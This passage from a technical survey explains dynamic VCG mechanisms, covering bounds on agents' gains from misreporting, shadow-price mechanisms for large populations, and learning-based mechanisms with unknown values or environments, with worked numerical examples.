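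In general, though, the online rule may also let an agent profit by claiming to be a type whose marginal contribution the operator overestimates, because it credits each agent with its estimated contribution. Parkes and colleagues bound the gain from lying by $4\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ for the policy and $3\varepsilon$ for errors in the payment. Their proof counts the payment error only once, although an error could both raise the payment for an honest report and lower it for a lie. The bound still holds if the agent reports on time, because the estimate of the total without the agent then doesn't depend on its report. For late reports, a safe bound would be somewhat higher.

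### Estimating decisions and payments from sampled futures

Parkes and colleagues use an algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng to find a good decision. Starting from the current state, the operator simulates each possible decision several times, drawing new arrivals from the forecast each time. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a chosen depth. It then works backwards through this tree, averaging over the samples for each decision and taking the best decision in each state. This gives an estimate of $V^*(h)$ and a decision for today. To set an agent's payment, the operator builds a second tree that starts from the state without that agent.

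The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. With three possible decisions, six samples of each and a depth of four periods, the tree has $(3 \times 6)^4$, or about 105,000, end points. Each additional period multiplies this by 18.

In the simulated café, the method used six samples and looked four periods ahead. To compare it with the exact policy, Parkes and colleagues also simulated a smaller café, with two channels and at most two arrivals per period. There the method achieved up to 96% of the exact policy's value in less than 1% of the computing time. In the larger café, ignoring customers who had no chance of being served before others removed about half of the waiting customers from the calculation. The method produced more total value than the best fixed price, particularly when demand was moderate, and usually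 more revenue.

A shortfall of 4% is small for the operator but may be large for a single customer. If 50 customers share a total value of 100, each gets 2 on average. A shortfall of 4 limits the gain from lying to 16, which is eight times what the average customer gets. The limit therefore does not rule out any lie that such a customer might tell. The simulated customers were always honest, so the results do not measure how much a customer could have gained by lying. Ironing avoids the problem by cancelling allocations that would reward a lie, but it works only for agents with a single value.

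### When one agent barely affects the price

In a large enough population, the limit on the gain from lying can become small even for a single agent. Zhang and Vasal (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Large Scale Network Utility Maximization*, study resources that the operator can divide finely, such as bandwidth. Under VCG, the operator solves the allocation problem once with everyone present, then again with each agent left out in turn. They replace these calculations with a single price for each resource, called the shadow price, which equals the value of having slightly more of it.

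Suppose $n$ identical users share $4n$ hours of machine time. A user who already has $x$ hours values more time at $10 - x$ per hour. The efficient allocation gives each user four hours, so more time is then worth 6 per hour to everyone. At a price of 6 per hour, each user pays 6 × 4 = 24. The VCG payment would be $24 - 8/(n-1)$, which is 22 with five users and 23.92 with 101.

A user can lower the price a little by understating its need, but then it also gets less machine time. If a user understates its value for every hour by the same amount, the most it can gain is

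$$\frac{8}{n^2-1}.$$

The gain is 0.33 with five users and 0.0008 with 100. It shrinks so quickly because one user's influence on the price and the amount of machine time worth giving up for a lower price are both roughly proportional to $1/n$.

Zhang and Vasal extend the mechanism to dynamic types. In each period, the agents report their current types, and the operator allocates the resources and charges each agent the current shadow prices. The operator only has to track what share of the population has each type, which simplifies the planning problem. With infinitely many agents, nobody can influence the price and honesty is a dominant strategy. For a finite population in which each allocated unit uses one unit of capacity, their limit on the gain from lying is

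$$\frac{2}{n^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_\theta L_\theta \sum_r C_r^2}{\min_{\theta,t} \rho_{\theta,t}^4}.$$

Here $C_r$ is the capacity of resource $r$, $L_\theta$ limits how fast type $\theta$'s value for an extra unit can change, and $\rho_{\theta,t}$ is the share of agents with type $\theta$ in period $t$.

The fourth power in the denominator makes this limit much weaker than the factor $1/n^2$ suggests. With ten equally common types, each share is 0.1 and its fourth power is 1/10,000, so it takes 100 agents for the $1/n^2$ factor to cancel it. If types change at random in a finite population, some type will probably have no agents in some period, and then the formula gives no limit. Zhang and Vasal prove the static version and state that the dynamic proof is similar but too long to include. They also assume a fixed population, so no agents arrive or leave.

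### Learning what the resource is worth

So far, the operator has had a correct model of demand. Without one, it can learn from experience if it serves the same agents many times, and the agents may be learning too. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) considers a cloud provider whose customers don't know what a service level is worth to them until they have used it. Even then, the benefit varies with traffic and machine failures. In each round, the provider assigns service levels and charges for them, and each customer then reports what it gained.

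VCG payments are harder to learn than the best allocation. Suppose a daily machine hour is worth about 10 to user A and 6 to user B. Once the operator is confident that A values the hour more, it should give every hour to A. But A's payment equals B's value for the hour, and the operator can learn more about B's value only by giving B some hours.

Kandasamy and colleagues' method therefore repeats the free trials in cycles. In each cycle, every customer first tries every service level at no charge, which takes $K$ rounds. The provider then uses its estimates to allocate service and set charges. In cycle $q$, this phase lasts for a number of rounds proportional to $K\sqrt q$. By the start of this phase, each customer has tried each level $q$ times, so the estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt q$. The errors in each cycle therefore cause a loss proportional to $K$, as do the trials. After $T$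 rounds there have been about $(T/K)^{2/3}$ cycles, so the total loss grows in proportion to $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Researchers call such a loss regret, measured here against what the VCG mechanism would have achieved if the operator had known all the values from the start. If regret were exactly $T^{2/3}$, it would be 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee slower growth in regret for total value, the agents' gains and the operator's gain all at once, even if everyone is honest. An operator that only had to find the best allocation could typically keep its regret to about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 after a million rounds.

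The operator also has to decide who bears the cost of its uncertainty about payments. Suppose it knows that the other agents could have had a total value between 55 and 65 without agent $i$, and that they get between 48 and 52 with it. The operator can favour the agent by charging the lowest payment consistent with these ranges, 55 − 52 = 3, or favour itself by charging the highest, 65 − 48 = 17. Both payments approach the correct one as the ranges narrow. An honest agent may lose money in the meantime, but its average loss per round approaches zero.

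### Learning how decisions affect the future

In Kandasamy and colleagues' model, today's allocation does not affect tomorrow's problem. Three later papers drop this assumption and have the operator learn a Markov decision process, including how its decisions change the state. The operator must then estimate what would happen under a policy it never carries out, the one that would be best if agent $i$ were absent.

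*Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the operator can run the same problem many times from the same starting state, as a data centre might do each day. The operator observes the state at every step and each agent's reported value for each decision, and it bills the agents at the end of the run. During about the first $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ runs, it charges nothing and ignores the reported values when choosing decisions. Instead, it steers toward states where it knows least about what will happen next. From these data it can estimate the value of any policy, including the best one for everyone except agent $i$.

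The loss in total value, each agent's loss and the operator's loss all grow no faster than about $T^{2/3}$. Lyu and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate. If the operator keeps learning after the first phase, its later decisions lose only about $\sqrt T$ in total value, but it has already lost about $T^{2/3}$ by exploring. The results require values and transition probabilities to be linear functions of a known set of features, which lets the operator draw conclusions about states it has rarely seen.

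An operator that cannot experiment has to rely on old records. *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a fixed set of $N$ past runs, each containing the states, the decisions and the agents' reported values. The operator estimates each policy's value pessimistically, which steers it away from decisions with few records. To set the payments, it combines a high and a low estimate depending on whom it wants to favour, as in the example with ranges.

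The loss in total value shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$ if the records adequately cover the efficient policy, so halving the loss takes eight times as many records. The possible loss to an honest agent and the possible gain from a lie shrink at the same rate, but these results also require records that cover other policies. If user A has always had the machine, the records contain nothing about what B would have done with it, so more records of the same kind do not help the operator set A's payment. The method also needs a family of functions rich enough to approximate the value of every policy.

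In the third paper, Leon and Etesami's (2025) *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, the market never returns to its starting state. The seller observes the state of the market and each bidder's reported value after every round. Whenever the seller changes its policy, it charges nothing until the market has settled into its new pattern. It also makes every possible decision in every state with at least a small probability $\delta$, so that it keeps learning about policies it would not otherwise use. With $n$ bidders, it updates its policy and payments by solving $n+1$ optimisation problems, one with all the bidders and one leaving out each bidder in turn.

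Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the loss in total value is at most

$$\varepsilon T + \delta^{-1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the average cost per round of making some decisions at random. Leon and Etesami state that the loss grows like $T^{2/3}$ if the seller knows $T$ and chooses $\varepsilon$ no larger than about $T^{-1/3}$. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ also requires a smaller $\delta$, which makes the second term larger. If the two shrink in proportion, the best choice is $\varepsilon$ of about $T^{-1/4}$, and the formula guarantees only $T^{3/4}$. After a million rounds, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000.

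The guarantee also requires that, whatever the seller does, the market can move from any state to any other in a single round with at least some fixed probability. This excludes many of the problems in which planning matters most. For example, a machine just leased for ten hours cannot be free again in the next hour.

### Lying early to influence what the operator learns

An agent who stays for many rounds may be willing to lose money on early lies if what the operator learns from them benefits the agent later. By contrast, the lies about future demand in the earlier section benefited the agent immediately.

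Suppose the operator learns from all reports and sets payments in its own favour. After B has had ten hours of machine time, the operator knows that an hour is worth 6 to B, give or take 3. It charges A the upper end of this range, 9, for an hour worth 10, so A gains 1 per day. A could instead report low values until the operator switches to B. After B has had 80 more hours, the margin of error has shrunk to 1, so A would pay 7. If A can then win the hour back with honest reports, it gains 3 per day instead of 1 and recovers the 80 it gave up within another 40 days.

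Kandasamy and colleagues prevent this by using only reports from the free trials. The schedule gives B the same number of trials whatever A reports, so A's reports affect only the operator's estimate of A's value. Lying over many rounds is then much like submitting a false bid to a static VCG mechanism, and A can gain no more from it than the operator's estimation errors allow. This holds even if A bases its lies on everything it has seen so far and the other agents are dishonest.

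If the operator uses all reports, it makes better use of its data and limits an honest agent's possible loss to about $\sqrt T$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. In return, the guarantee of honesty becomes weaker and assumes that the other agents are honest. The other methods also differ in which lies their guarantees cover:

| Method | Lies the guarantee covers | What it assumes about the other agents |
|---|---|---|
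| Kandasamy and colleagues, using free trials only | Any | Nothing |
| Kandasamy and colleagues, using all reports | Any | They are honest |
| Lyu and colleagues, learning from new runs | Reporting as if the agent had a different, fixed set of values | They report from fixed sets of values, true or false |
| Lyu and colleagues, learning from old records | Reporting as if the agent had a different, fixed set of values | They report from fixed sets of values, true or false |
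| Leon and Etesami | Any | Their reports depend only on the current state and decision |

Therefore, neither paper by Lyu and colleagues covers an agent who lies at first and becomes honest later. When the operator learns from new runs, the agent at least cannot influence the first phase of exploration. For the case where the operator learns from old records, Lyu and colleagues assume that past runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But if the records come from an earlier mechanism that responded to reports, agents may already have influenced which decisions the operator tried.

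Leon and Etesami point out that a bidder can do more damage when the market never restarts, because a lie may push the market into a bad state for many rounds. They assume that every state can always be reached, which keeps such damage from lasting, and the random decisions keep the seller collecting information about all its options. Their analysis does not cover bidders who respond to each other over time, for example by taking turns to bid low.

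Even where these guarantees apply, they limit an agent's average gain from lying per round, not the total. The most an agent can gain by lying over $T$ rounds may grow like $T^{2/3}$, which may be worth the effort for an agent who stays for a million rounds. The learning methods also assume a fixed group of agents. An agent who stays for only a few rounds has little time to profit from an early lie, but the operator also has little time to learn what the resource is worth to them.
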